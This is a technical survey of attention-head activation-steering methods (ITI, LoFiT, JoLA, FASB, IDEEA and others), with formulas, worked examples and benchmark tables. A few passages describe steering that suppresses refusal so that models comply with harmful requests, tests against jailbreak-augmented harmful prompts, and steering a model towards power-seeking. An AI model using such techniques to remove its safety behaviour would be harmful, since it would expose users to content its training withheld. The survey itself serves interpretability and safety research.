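With these weights, ITI amplifies a head's difference most where the two sets of examples are least separated, as measured by d/σ, the number of standard deviations between their averages. If the averages are 1.5σ apart in one head and 0.3σ apart in another, an α of 15 moves both heads by 15σ, which is 10 times the first head's difference and 50 times the second's. The second head's direction is more likely to be noise, so ITI relies on its selection step to leave weak heads out. This may partly explain why steering all 1,024 heads did poorly in the 2023 experiment and worked best at a much lower α.

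A difference of means taken from the residual stream contains still more, because it sums the differences in everything the model has added to the stream by that layer, including the token's initial vector and the outputs of all earlier heads and MLPs. Selecting a few heads leaves out almost all of these differences.

ITI also changes more layers than the standard recipe, which adds one vector at one layer. Its 48 heads are spread over several layers, and each of those layers receives its own b. Researchers can also add residual vectors at several layers, so this is not an advantage of heads as such, but it can easily distort a comparison. The differences of means come from an unsteered model, while during steering the later layers receive a stream that the earlier vectors have already shifted.

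### A worked example with two heads

Suppose a layer has two heads, each with two outputs, and the residual stream has four numbers. Head A's difference of means is (2, 0) and carries the property of interest. Head B's is (0, 3) and reflects something off-target, such as the length of the answers. If A writes to the first two coordinates of the stream and B to the last two, the difference of means for the attention output is (2, 0, 0, 3). Adding this to the stream promotes the property but pushes even harder towards long answers. Steering A alone adds (2, 0, 0, 0), which promotes only the property.

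A researcher working in the stream could get the same result by deleting the last number if the heads write to separate coordinates, but not if the coordinates overlap. Suppose A's slice of the output projection copies its first number into coordinates 1 and 2, turning (2, 0) into (2, 2, 0, 0), and B's slice copies its second number into coordinates 2 and 3, turning (0, 3) into (0, 3, 3, 0). The difference in the stream is now (2, 5, 3, 0). Deleting the second coordinate removes half of A's contribution, and keeping it keeps half of B's. The researcher also can't work out the split from the total, because (2, 5, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 3, 0) have the same sum. To recover A's part, the researcher has to record the heads separately, before the projection sums them.

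Recording the heads separately doesn't always help. If B's slice turned (0, 3) into (3, 3, 0, 0), the total would be (5, 5, 0, 0), which points in the same direction as A's (2, 2, 0, 0). Steering A alone would then be the same as steering the stream at 40% of the strength.

The example also assumes that the researcher knows which head to steer. Probe accuracy can't establish this, because B's outputs also differ between the two sets of examples, so a probe on B might be just as accurate as one on A. Ranking heads by probe accuracy removes those whose outputs don't differ between the two sets, but it keeps heads like B, whose outputs differ for the wrong reason.

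One can also remove off-target differences without looking at heads. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) compare the target concept with several other concepts instead of a single contrasting set. They then keep only the part of the residual vector that lies along directions where the target's activations vary more than those of the other concepts. They tested this on ten concepts, using training sets in which about 90% of the examples came from one cluster of topics. This skew cut the score of an unfiltered vector from 0.565 to 0.306 on a scale from 0 to 2, and the vector's cosine similarity with the topic direction was 0.85. The filtered vector scored 0.543, with a similarity of 0.07. Some of what the difference of means mixes together in the stream can therefore be separated again, given examples of enough other concepts.

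### Function vectors: selecting heads but steering the stream

If the benefit comes from choosing heads, it should remain when one adds the chosen heads' contributions to the residual stream as a single vector. Todd, Li and colleagues built such vectors in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) to study in-context learning, in which a model infers a task from examples in its prompt. A prompt might list several words with their opposites, followed by a new word.

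"Function Vectors in Large Language Models" selects heads by activation patching, which replaces part of a model's activations with values from another input to measure the effect on the answer. The researchers first averaged each head's output at the last token over many prompts with correct examples. They then ran the model on prompts with shuffled examples, which obscured the task, and replaced one head's output with its stored average. The head's score was the resulting rise in the probability of the correct answer, averaged over many tasks. They kept the ten highest-scoring heads of the 448 in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters.

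The function vector for a task is the sum of the selected heads' average outputs ā after projection:

v = Σ W_O⁽ʰ⁾ā⁽ʰ⁾

The heads come from several layers, but the sum enters the residual stream at one layer, about a third of the way through the model. No head receives its own vector. Unlike ITI's vectors, v is a sum of averages with nothing subtracted.

Across six tasks, GPT-J answered 5.5% of questions correctly with no examples in the prompt. Adding the average of the whole residual stream at that layer raised this to 9.5%, while adding the function vector raised it to 57.5%. In Llama 2 70B, the function vector raised accuracy from 8.2% to 83.8%. These results cover only questions the models can answer when given ten examples.

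This is good evidence that selecting heads can produce a better residual vector, even when the steering takes place in the stream. But Todd and colleagues' main comparison somewhat favors function vectors because it doesn't include a difference of means. The average stream contains everything that the prompts have in common with ordinary text, which a difference of means would cancel.

The method used to select heads also matters. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) ranked heads in two ways, by the patching score and by how consistently their outputs represent a concept across prompt formats. Both rankings placed heads from similar layers near the top, but their top 20s had almost no heads in common. A head can evidently represent a concept consistently and still have little measurable effect on the answer. This adds to the doubt about ITI's ranking, although ITI uses probe accuracy, which differs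 from both of these measures.

Function vectors also have to be scaled up a lot. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) measured how much the residual stream changes at the steered layer when a prompt's shuffled examples are replaced with correct ones. The vectors that steered well were 77 times as long as the median change in a Qwen model and 26 times as long in a Llama model. They had 54% of the effect in Qwen, and 82% in Llama, of copying the last token's activations from the correct prompt at that layer and all later ones. Vectors scaled to the length of the median change had very little effect, and so did copying the activation at only one layer.

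Shih and colleagues tested only one task per model and chose settings where steering was effective, but their result suggests that a function vector does not simply restore the state that correct examples would have produced. In Qwen, several other structured directions of the same size also worked, so size may account for much of the effect there. ITI's shift of 15 standard deviations is also far outside the normal range. So when a head-based vector beats a residual one, it is worth checking whether the two differ in scale as well as direction.

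### What later layers receive

Li and colleagues' argument that steering a few heads is less intrusive holds only within the steered layer. The next layer computes its queries, keys and values from the residual stream, which now includes b, so steering also affects unselected heads. Adding b directly to the stream has the same effect.

A vector added to the residual stream also acts as a steering vector for each later head. Suppose we add the same vector s to the stream of every token. If a later head computes its values with the matrix W_V, and we ignore the rescaling before attention, each value shifts by W_V s. The head's attention weights sum to one, so its output also shifts by W_V s, whichever tokens it attends to. Each later head thus gets its own constant vector, but a researcher cannot choose these vectors independently because they all come from s.

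In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) measured how much steering refusal depends on redirecting attention. They steered the residual stream of three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, adding a difference-of-means vector to make the models refuse harmless requests and subtracting it to make them comply with harmful ones. They ran each model twice for every new token. They saved the attention weights from the first, unsteered run and used them in the second, steered run, so that every head attended to the same tokens as it had without steering.

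Steering still mostly worked. The share of harmful requests that the models complied with fell from 80–85% to 70–74%. Over both directions of steering and all three models, freezing the attention weights cost 8.83% of the effect on average, while freezing the values cost 64%. Removing only the direct shift W_V s cost 47%. For refusal, then, steering mainly changes the information that later heads pass on, and has much less to do with where they look. MLPs matter too, since removing the vector's direct effect on them cost about 45%. (These losses overlap, so they do not sum to 100%.)

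Cheng and colleagues also traced the connections that carry the vector's effect through the model. About a tenth of the connections from the steered layer onwards were enough to recover 85% of this effect. In two of the models, they repeated this for two more vectors, found by training. The cosine similarities between the three vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42, but their sets of connections overlapped by roughly 90%. Vectors found in different ways can therefore act through much the same later components. Head-based vectors may do the same, but the study did not steer heads, and refusal may be simpler than other behaviours.

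### Steered tokens stay in the key-value cache

Models usually store the keys and values of past tokens in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them, because later tokens attend to earlier ones. Steering with either a head vector or a residual vector changes a token's residual stream, which changes the keys and values that later layers compute from it. These remain in the cache, so turning steering off halfway through a conversation does not remove its effect on the tokens already stored. If steering continues, each new token receives the vector directly and also attends to keys and values that earlier steering altered.

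Xenos and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B towards five concepts in 20-turn conversations, keeping the cache throughout. When they added a difference-of-means vector to the residual stream, the share of replies that were both fluent and on the concept fell from 36% to 10%, as the model got stuck repeating itself. The cache may have contributed, but they did not compare this with a run that recomputed the earlier tokens without steering. Even in such a run, the repetitive text would remain in the conversation and could encourage more repetition. The share fell less with their filtered vector, from 93% to 80%, and with a written instruction in the system prompt, from 91% to 71%.

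Changing the cache directly suggests that steering keys disrupts the output more easily than steering values. *Knowledge Packs* (2026) added steering vectors to stored keys, and the output's coherence dropped to 27% at a strength of 1. Adding vectors only to stored values changed the coding style of two models with no loss of coherence at moderate strengths, though a Qwen model's coherence fell to 20% at a strength of 3. This fits the refusal study, where the useful effect of steering also came mostly through the values.

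### Steering queries redirects attention

Some methods steer a head's queries instead of its output, and the bias equivalence does not cover them. Let q be the current token's query, k_j the key of token j, r a steering vector and λ its strength. The steered attention score is

(q + λr) · k_j / √128 = q · k_j / √128 + λ(r · k_j) / √128

for a head with 128 numbers. The added term depends on the key, so it differs between tokens. Adding the same amount to every score would leave the attention weights unchanged, which means that r acts only through differences between keys, r · (k_j − k_i). By contrast, a vector added to a head's output leaves the weights in that head as they were.

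Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik argue in *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) that this redirection is a major reason query steering damages general ability. On ordinary tasks with about 250 tokens of context, fewer than 30 tokens received 80% of a head's attention. Steering moved attention from these "focus" tokens to the rest. In one example, a model steered towards seeking power claimed that a maths problem didn't give the price of a pizza, although it did.

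Removing every component of r that changes the attention weights would fix this but would also remove the steering, since query steering works only by changing those weights. Even removing just the directions that account for 20% of the variation in the keys eliminated most of the steering effect.

Their method, SKOP (steering via key-orthogonal projections), removes less of r. For each head, it collects the differences between the keys of focus tokens and the keys of other tokens, finds the few directions that account for 90% of their total squared size, and removes these from r. The vector can then still shift attention among the focus tokens, but it draws much less attention away from them. SKOP applies this correction only to the 20% of heads where r would disturb the balance most.

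Luo and colleagues compared SKOP with other methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The TruthfulQA column shows the benchmark's main score (true × informative). The ability column shows the mean score on four tests of instruction following, science, common sense and mathematics, and the last column shows the mathematics score separately.

| Method | What it changes | TruthfulQA | Ability | Mathematics |
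|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.1 | 59.6 | 75.2 |
| Contrastive activation addition | Residual stream | 76.8 | 20.3 | 14.0 |
| ITI, all heads | Head outputs | 66.8 | 26.4 | 20.6 |
| Query steering | Queries | 66.1 | 26.6 | 22.5 |
| SKOP | Queries | 65.9 | 55.5 | 66.6 |

SKOP kept almost all of query steering's gain on TruthfulQA and avoided most of the damage. It also did less harm than query steering when the model had to find a fact in a long text. With 16,000 tokens of context, the model found the fact 97.8% of the time without steering, 72.6% with query steering and 88.2% with SKOP.

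The table is not a fair test of ITI. To treat all methods alike, Luo and colleagues steered every head in every layer, which removes the head selection that ITI depends on. They also chose each method's strength only for its steering effect and then measured the model's ability at that strength, so the larger losses in ability may partly reflect stronger settings.

In the ITI row, steering head outputs reduced ability about as much as steering queries did. Adding a vector to a head's output cannot redirect attention in that head, so the damage must have another source, possibly changed attention in later layers or the distorted outputs themselves. If changed attention is the cause, and most of the intended effect travels through the values, as the refusal study suggests, then freezing the attention weights during steering might keep most of the behaviour and lose less ability. Cheng and colleagues'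 freezing test measured only refusal, so it does not show whether this would work.

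## LoFiT: learning each head's vector by gradient descent

ITI computes each head's vector from recorded activations and uses the model's answers only to choose K and α. LoFiT (localized fine-tuning; Yin, Ye and Durrett, 2024) keeps ITI's form of intervention but learns the vectors by gradient descent, which repeatedly measures the error in the model's output and adjusts the vectors to reduce it.

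### Two stages of training

The first stage selects the heads. Every head in the model receives a vector A of 128 scaling factors, all close to zero at the start, and its output becomes

(1 + A) ⊙ a

where ⊙ multiplies the two vectors number by number. The model's own weights stay fixed, and training changes only the scaling factors so as to minimise

−Σ log p(yₜ | question, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) + λ Σ |A|

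The first term is the cross-entropy loss on the tokens yₜ of the correct answer. The second penalises large scaling factors, which pushes most of them towards zero. LoFiT then ranks the heads by the length of A and keeps the top K.

The second stage discards the scaling factors and trains one vector v for each selected head, whose output becomes

a + v

The data are the same and the loss is again cross-entropy. Training determines both the direction and the length of v, so there is no σ or α to set.

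As with ITI, these vectors merge into one constant vector per layer, so LoFiT amounts to training an output-projection bias to which only the selected heads contribute. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the residual stream just after attention, summed over tokens, then the gradient for v is W_Oᵀ G. This gradient depends only on the part of G that lies in directions the head can write to. Because the model computes the loss with all the vectors in place, training also accounts for how steering in earlier layers shifts the stream that later layers receive. ITI's measurements don't account for this because they come from an unsteered model.

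LoFiT selects heads by scaling them, then steers them by adding vectors. Yin and colleagues also tried selecting heads by training an additive vector for every head and keeping those with the longest vectors, but average accuracy was lower (69.9% against 73.4%). They suggest that scaling is less prone to overfitting because it can only amplify or weaken what a head already outputs.

LoFiT steered 3% of the heads in most experiments and 10% in comparisons with other kinds of fine-tuning. In Llama 2-7B, 3% means 32 heads and 32 × 128 = 4,096 trained numbers, as many as in a single residual-stream vector, and 10% means 96 heads and about 12,000 numbers. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a widely used method that adds the product of two thin trainable matrices to a weight matrix, trained 4.19 million numbers in the same model, about 340 times as many as LoFiT at 10%. LoFiT's first stage trains another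 131,000 scaling factors, but the final model doesn't need them.

### Results from 2024 on three tasks

Yin and colleagues tested LoFiT on Gemma-7B and on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. Besides TruthfulQA, they used CLUTRR and MQuAKE. In CLUTRR, the model reads a short story about a family and works out how two characters are related. In MQuAKE, the model is told to imagine that some fact is different and answer a question that depends on it. The training sets had between 134 and 326 examples.

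For TruthfulQA, LoFiT replaces cross-entropy with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers and raises the probability of the true one relative to the false one. The table shows accuracy in Llama 2-7B, averaged over two random seeds, and uses the multiple-choice score for TruthfulQA. Representation engineering adds a measured vector to one whole layer.

| Method | Vectors or weights | TruthfulQA | MQuAKE | CLUTRR |
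|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 28.4 | 18.9 | 64.7 |
| ITI | Measured, 32 heads | 33.4 | 34.5 | 68.2 |
| Representation engineering | Measured, one layer | 46.8 | 37.9 | 66.2 |
| LoFiT | Trained, 32 heads | 58.1 | 73.4 | 89.7 |
| LoFiT | Trained, 96 heads | 56.3 | 73.7 | 92.0 |
| LoRA | Trained weights | 52.6 | 75.0 | 91.1 |

LoFiT beat both measured methods by a wide margin on every task, and the pattern was the same in the other two models. It was about as accurate as LoRA. On average over the three tasks (with two scores for TruthfulQA), LoFiT with 10% of the heads scored 1.5 points higher than LoRA in Llama 2-7B and 0.5 higher in Llama 2-13B, but 1.2 lower in Gemma-7B. On four other tests of common sense, reading and mathematics, LoRA scored 1.3 points higher than LoFiT in both Llama models.

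Of the two measured methods, steering a whole layer did better on TruthfulQA than steering heads, by 9 to 13 points in all three models. On CLUTRR, steering heads did better, slightly or clearly depending on the model. The two methods also compute their vectors differently, and Yin and colleagues fixed ITI's share of heads at 3%, so these results don't isolate the effect of where to steer. They do show that ITI doesn't always outperform steering a whole layer.

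The TruthfulQA column favours LoFiT somewhat, because DPO trains nearly the same thing that the multiple-choice score measures. However, LoFiT also improved free-text answers. With GPT-4 as judge, the main score (true × informative) for Llama 2-7B was 33.1% without steering, 42.6% with ITI, 56.6% with LoRA and 58.9% with LoFiT. Some of the published answers also suggest that training can do more than make a model cautious. When asked who directed *Return of the Jedi*, the model named George Lucas both without steering and with ITI, but correctly named Richard Marquand with LoFiT.

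Training LoFiT on TruthfulQA did little harm to accuracy on other benchmarks. In Llama 2-7B-Chat, average accuracy on TriviaQA, Natural Questions and MMLU was 60.0% before training and 60.5% with LoFiT, compared with 58.8% for LoRA and 56.9% for ITI. ITI lowered each of the three scores by two to four points, although in 2023 it had raised all three in LLaMA-7B.

### How much the choice of heads matters

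Yin and colleagues also trained vectors for heads selected in other ways, which separates the effect of the vectors from that of the heads. On TruthfulQA with Llama 2-7B, ITI's measured vectors on ITI's heads scored 33.4%. Trained vectors scored 57.1% on heads selected by ITI's ranking, 58.1% on LoFiT's own heads, and 46.6% even on randomly chosen heads. Training the vectors therefore added almost 24 points, and switching from ITI's ranking to LoFiT's selection added one.

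This experiment also compares heads with accurate probes to random heads, which the 2023 paper did not do, though only for trained vectors. Over all tasks and models, random heads averaged 69.4%, ITI's heads 71.9% and LoFiT's heads 73.4%. Probe accuracy is evidently a useful guide for choosing heads on average, but not on every task. On CLUTRR, ITI's heads did worse than random ones in all three models, by one to three points.

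They also trained vectors for one task on heads selected for another. The task's own heads did consistently better for TruthfulQA and MQuAKE. Heads selected for another task scored up to ten points lower on TruthfulQA, and in Llama 2-13B they could do worse than random heads. Using another task's heads made little difference for CLUTRR. Different tasks shared less than a third of their selected heads, while two runs on the same task with different random seeds selected roughly the same ones, so the differences between tasks are not just noise.

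Selecting heads may not be necessary for high accuracy. RED (representation editing), which trains scaling factors and offsets in every layer without selecting heads, averaged 74.5% in Llama 2-7B, compared with LoFiT's 74.1%. But it used about 20 times as many trained parameters, and training it on TruthfulQA reduced average accuracy on the three other question sets from 60.0% to 57.9%. Selecting heads may therefore do more to limit side effects than to improve accuracy on the task itself. A closer test would train a single residual-stream vector of 4,096 numbers with the same loss as LoFiT's 32 head vectors, but Yin and colleagues did not run this test.

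### JoLA: choosing heads while training the edits

LoFiT can't change its selection once the second stage begins, and the experimenter has to choose K. Lai, Fraser and Titov (2025), in *Joint Localization and Activation Editing for Low-Resource Fine-Tuning*, combined the two stages in a method called JoLA. Every head has a vector m of scaling factors and an additive vector v, and each of the two has a gate between 0 and 1:

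(1 + g_m m) ⊙ a + g_v v

When both gates are zero, the head works as it did before. During training, the gates take random values from a distribution that can produce exactly zero, and training adjusts the probability of zero. The loss is cross-entropy plus a penalty proportional to the expected number of open gates, so a gate tends to stay open only if its edit reduces the cross-entropy by more than the penalty. All gates start open, and many close during training. The experimenter chooses the size of the penalty instead of K, to similar effect.

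Without fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 53.7% on eight commonsense benchmarks. After fine-tuning on 200 examples per task, it averaged 56.2% with LoFiT, 66.6% with LoRA and 70.6% with JoLA.

Lai and colleagues probably overstate the gap between their method and LoFiT. They averaged each baseline's results over five settings instead of reporting its best one, and one of the two learning rates they tried for LoFiT's vectors was a tenth of the lowest that Yin and colleagues had used. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, their LoFiT baseline scored 12 points below the model without fine-tuning, which looks more like failed training than a limit of the method.

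Some of JoLA's gain also comes from learning how to format an answer. On WinoGrande, where each question has two options, the smallest model tested scored 2.5% without training and 49.3% with JoLA. Guessing would give 50%, so the model had mostly learned to answer in the expected form.

### REAL: a better ranking helps measured vectors more

A linear probe can miss information that doesn't lie along a single direction. In REAL, Zhan and colleagues replaced ITI's probe for each head with a small neural network called a vector-quantised autoencoder. It compresses the head output, cuts the result into eight pieces and replaces each piece with the nearest of 32 stored vectors, producing a sequence of eight codes. They trained the network to reconstruct the original output from these codes and to give similar codes to answers with the same label.

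Two more small networks then estimate how likely each sequence of codes is among true answers and among false ones. The ratio of the two likelihoods is the answer's score. A head ranks highly if a randomly chosen true answer usually scores higher than a randomly chosen false one.

This ranking works with both measured and trained vectors, but it helps measured ones more. On TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, Llama 2-7B scored 32.9% with ITI and 39.3% with measured vectors on REAL's heads. With trained vectors, switching to REAL's heads raised the score only from 58.1% to 59.6%. In all three models where Zhan and colleagues tried both kinds of vector, REAL's heads added four to seven points with measured vectors and about 1.4 with trained ones. One explanation is that training can adapt a vector to whichever heads are chosen.

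In free text, using REAL's heads again helped measured vectors more than trained ones. In Llama 2-7B-Chat, the main score rose from 3.4% to 21.4% with measured vectors and from 12.7% to 21.4% with trained vectors. Trained vectors still gained much more than they did on multiple choice, so the choice of heads may matter more for them than it appeared to from the multiple-choice scores. The free-text scores are hard to interpret, though, because the judge, GPT-5 mini, rated only about 5% of the unsteered model's answers as informative.

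The largest improvement in the paper, 81.5% relative to ITI, is on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where ITI reduced accuracy from 40.2% to 24.5%. With REAL's heads, accuracy was 44.4%, only about four points higher than with no steering.

### Steer2Edit: measured vectors as weight edits

Training is not the only alternative to adding a measured vector. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, used measured vectors to decide how to change the weights of individual heads and MLP neurons, with a formula instead of gradient descent. For a head, the starting point is r, the difference of means of its layer's whole attention output. The head's score is the cosine similarity between r and its own average contribution to the stream:

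g = cos(r, W_O ā)

A positive score means that the head usually writes in the direction of r, and a negative score that it writes against it. The method then changes the head's slice of the output projection to

W_O + β r̂ kᵀ, with k = W_Oᵀ r̂ / ‖W_Oᵀ r̂‖

where r̂ is r scaled to length one. The size of the edit, β, has the same sign as g and is zero for heads whose score is close to zero.

The edit multiplies the part of the head's contribution along r by 1 + β/‖W_Oᵀ r̂‖ and leaves the part perpendicular to r unchanged. This resembles the scaling in LoFiT's first stage, but along a single direction. Its effect depends on the head's output for each token, so adding a constant vector to the residual stream cannot reproduce it.

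Sun and colleagues compared Steer2Edit with ITI on Llama 2-7B-Chat, using harmful requests with added text designed to get past the model's safety training. The unedited model refused 49.9% of them and averaged 35.5% on tests of common sense, code and mathematics. A version of ITI with 96 heads raised refusals to 70.5% and lowered the ability score to 27.2%. Steer2Edit raised refusals to 88.2% with nearly the same ability score as ITI, 28.0%. Each method chose its own components, as they point out, so the result doesn't show whether Steer2Edit's advantage comes from editing weights or from choosing different places to intervene.

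The evidence on truthfulness is weaker. With the edit, Llama-3-8B-Instruct preferred a true answer to a false one on 53.1% of TruthfulQA questions, up from 40.3% but just above the 50% expected from guessing. A variant that edited every component scored 58.0% on this test and 0% on the ability tests, so a model can score higher on truthfulness even when it can no longer do other tasks.

### What training costs

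Training a vector does not necessarily take more labelled data than measuring one. Yin and colleagues gave ITI and LoFiT the same few hundred examples. With 100 or fewer examples, LoFiT did better than LoRA on CLUTRR and MQuAKE. But cross-entropy training requires correct answers for the model to reproduce, while a difference of means needs only two sets of text that differ in the target property.

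Training also requires computing gradients through the whole model, which takes much more memory than recording activations. Training time is modest for models of this size. Lai and colleagues report that JoLA finished within two hours on one A100 GPU for most tasks with an 8-billion-parameter model. REAL's networks take about 50 seconds per head to train, or 14 hours for 1,024 heads trained one after another, but they can be trained in parallel.

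Each new behaviour needs another training run, and usually a new search for settings. Yin and colleagues used different learning rates and penalties for different tasks and models, and their test with heads chosen for other tasks suggests that selecting the heads again is also worthwhile.

A trained vector is also harder to adjust afterwards. Halving a difference-of-means vector should weaken its effect, and negating it should reverse the effect. The same may not hold for LoFiT's vectors, because LoFiT optimises them at only one strength and in one direction. It also optimises them together, so if one head's vector is removed, the others are still adapted to its presence.

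A less tangible drawback is that the learned vector doesn't correspond to a known difference between two sets of text. A difference of means can contain off-target differences, but researchers can look for them in the examples. Gradient descent can fit the vector to anything that lowers the loss, including the format of the answers, as with JoLA on WinoGrande.

To interpret LoFiT's vectors, Yin and colleagues identified the vocabulary items that some of them promote most. Several vectors trained on CLUTRR promoted words such as "cousin", "father" and "sister", and some trained on TruthfulQA promoted "actual", "except" and "rarely". These words fit the tasks, but the same lists contain fragments such as "BCETO" and "ocy", and a list of ten words is little evidence of how a vector affects later layers.

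## FASB and IDEEA: head vectors that depend on the input

ITI adds the same vectors to every answer, including those that were already right. Newer models often answer correctly without steering. Llama 2-7B-Chat, for example, answers about two thirds of TruthfulQA's questions truthfully, and on those questions ITI can only leave the answer true or make it worse. ITI also assumes that one direction per head suits every input. FASB and IDEEA still add one vector to each selected head, but FASB varies the vector's strength with the input, while IDEEA varies its direction.

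### FASB: a strength that depends on the answer so far

*Steering When Necessary* (Cheng, Gan and colleagues, 2025) presents FASB (flexible activation steering with backtracking), which uses the same probes to select the heads and then to monitor the answer as the model writes it.

FASB has two ways of selecting heads. The first ranks heads by probe accuracy, as ITI does, keeps the top ones (24 for TruthfulQA) and uses each probe's weights as that head's steering vector θ. The second needs no training. It computes the average output μ₊ over true answers and μ₋ over false ones, and estimates the probability that an output a belongs to a true answer as

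sigmoid((cos(a, μ₊) − cos(a, μ₋)) / 0.1)

It again keeps the heads that classify best, but θ is now the difference of means, μ₊ − μ₋.

While the model writes, FASB averages the selected heads' estimates that the answer is false. If this average, p, exceeds a threshold β, FASB deletes the last s tokens and the model writes them again with steering. The output of each selected head becomes

a + rθ, with r = αp

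for all tokens from that point on. If p never exceeds β, the answer remains unsteered. Monitoring starts at token s and stops after the first intervention, so r is constant for the rest of the answer.

Suppose the model answers the question about smashing a mirror with "If you smash a mirror, you will have seven years of bad", which is 13 tokens if each word and the comma count as one. The settings are α = 60, β = 0.4 and s = 10, and the probabilities are invented. At the tenth token, "seven", p is 0.36, which is below β, so the model continues. At "bad", p reaches 0.47, so FASB deletes the last ten tokens, which leaves "If you smash", and sets r to 60 × 0.47 = 28.2. The model then continues from "smash" with 28.2θ added to each of the 24 heads, and might write that the glass will break.

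Deleting the tokens also removes their keys and values from the cache. Without this step, the steered model would still attend to "seven years of bad" and have to finish a sentence that is already false.

Monitoring adds little computation, because the model computes the head outputs anyway and each probe needs only 128 multiplications per token. Backtracking adds at most ten tokens per answer. An interface that shows text as the model writes it would have to hold back the last few tokens, in case FASB deletes them.

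### Which parts of FASB help

The table shows results for Llama 2-7B-Chat on TruthfulQA. The last five rows each change one part of the version with probes.

| Method | True × informative | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5 | 33.4 |
| Contrastive activation addition (residual stream) | 60.0 | 34.0 |
| ITI | 76.1 | 38.3 |
| FASB with probes | 80.6 | 48.7 |
| FASB with averages | 83.9 | 46.1 |
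| Same strength for all flagged answers | 82.1 | 43.0 |
| Threshold of zero (steers every answer) | 78.2 | 46.6 |
| Decision based on the question alone | 72.6 | 41.9 |
| No backtracking | 62.1 | 35.0 |
| Restart from the first token | 81.6 | 48.8 |

Both versions of FASB beat ITI. Making the strength proportional to p helped on multiple choice but not in free text, where a constant strength did slightly better. Basing the decision on the question alone did worse on both kinds of task, which makes sense because the same question can get a true or a false answer.

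FASB may rarely leave an answer unsteered. At a threshold of 0.4, which gave the main result, Cheng, Gan and colleagues count 407 answers with a detected deviation. They used two-fold cross-validation, so if the count covers one half of the 817 questions, FASB steered almost every answer. In 304 of the 407, the deviation was detected within the first ten tokens, so going back ten tokens meant starting the answer again. In most cases, then, FASB was close to ITI with a strength chosen from a short first draft. This would explain why steering every answer lowered the score by only 2.4 points.

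The unsteered model's score is also hard to reconcile with the other results. With a threshold of 0.9, FASB should rarely intervene, so it should score about the same as the unsteered model. But it scored 54.9%, compared with 66.5% for the unsteered model, and 84.4% of its answers were informative, compared with 99.5%. Very weak steering (α = 2) also gave 84.4% informative answers. Perhaps the unsteered model ran with a different prompt. This affects the argument for backtracking. Without backtracking, FASB scored 62.1%, which is below the unsteered model's score, and Cheng, Gan and colleagues conclude from this that steering after detection comes too late. If the unsteered score were really about 54.9%, 62.1% would be an improvement, though still 18 points below the full method.

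On six other multiple-choice tasks, FASB raised average accuracy from 65.1% to 78.8%, compared with 65.8% for ITI. Most of the gain came from three tasks. Accuracy rose from 60.2% to 93.5% on StoryCloze, where the model picks the ending of a story, but only from 60.2% to 62.4% on MMLU. If FASB applies its probes to each listed option and steers according to their output, it shifts the model's activations differently for options the probes classify as false than for those they classify as true. Part of the gain could then come from the probes' accuracy as classifiers rather than from a change in the model's own ranking of the options.

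### IDEEA: several directions per head

Answers can be false in different ways, and a shift that corrects one kind of falsehood may not correct another. *IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives each head several directions and selects one for each token. Like ITI, it requires no gradient descent and steers the heads with the most accurate probes.

For each head, IDEEA splits the outputs for true answers into n clusters and does the same for false answers. It uses K-means, which groups points around n averages called centroids. It then pairs each false centroid C₋ with one true centroid C₊, and each pair gives a vector v = C₊ − C₋. There are n! ways to form the pairs. IDEEA chooses the one whose vectors point in the most similar directions, that is, the one that maximises

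Σ cos(vᵢ, vⱼ), summed over all pairs i < j

With at most six clusters there are no more than 720 possibilities, so the program can try them all.

Suppose a head's outputs are two-dimensional, with false centroids at (−3, 0) and (3, 0) and true centroids at (−4, 2) and (5, 2). Pairing left with left and right with right gives the vectors (−1, 2) and (2, 2), which have a cosine similarity of 0.32. Pairing left with right gives (8, 2) and (−7, 2), with a similarity of −0.87, so IDEEA uses the first pairing. If all clusters are the same size, ITI would add a multiple of the average vector, (0.5, 2), to every output. IDEEA can move an output near (−3, 0) up and slightly left, and one near (3, 0) up and to the right.

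Wang and colleagues tried two rules for selecting the vector. "Nearest-cluster" finds the centroid closest to the head's current output a, whether true or false, and uses the vector of its pair. "Min-perp" selects the vector with the smallest component perpendicular to a:

‖v − (v·a / a·a) a‖

The rule is meant to change the direction of *a* as little as possible and so preserve what the head already represents. As written, however, it doesn't distinguish a vector that points along *a* from one that points in the opposite direction, since neither has a component perpendicular to *a*.

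With θ(a) for the selected vector scaled to length one, the head's output becomes

a + ασθ(a)

This is ITI's formula except that θ now depends on a. With a single cluster, the two methods are identical.

### Results and ablations for IDEEA

The table shows the main TruthfulQA score (true × informative) for six instruction-tuned models. SEA (spectral editing of activations) applies a fixed linear map to the residual stream in several layers, keeping directions associated with the positive examples and removing those associated with the negative ones. The averages in the last row are calculated from the rows above.

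| Model | None | ITI | Contrastive activation addition | SEA | IDEEA (min-perp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 56.7 | 50.9 | 75.7 | 87.3 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 70.6 | 75.2 | 74.7 | 83.5 | 79.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 77.7 | 81.0 | 77.0 | 78.5 | 79.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 68.9 | 68.1 | 70.4 | 72.7 | 81.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 58.5 | 77.0 | 69.4 | 74.9 | 74.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 27.9 | 46.3 | 29.4 | 27.1 | 57.2 |
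| Average | 60.1 | 66.4 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 75.2 |

Min-perp beat ITI by nearly nine points on average, although ITI did slightly better on Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Wang and colleagues report an average relative gain over the unsteered model of 34.2%, about double SEA's 17.4%. Much of that gap comes from the smallest model, whose score doubled from a low starting point. Without it, the averages are about 20% for min-perp and 21% for SEA. Each of the five test folds contains only about 80 questions, and ITI's scores for two of the models varied by about seven points between folds.

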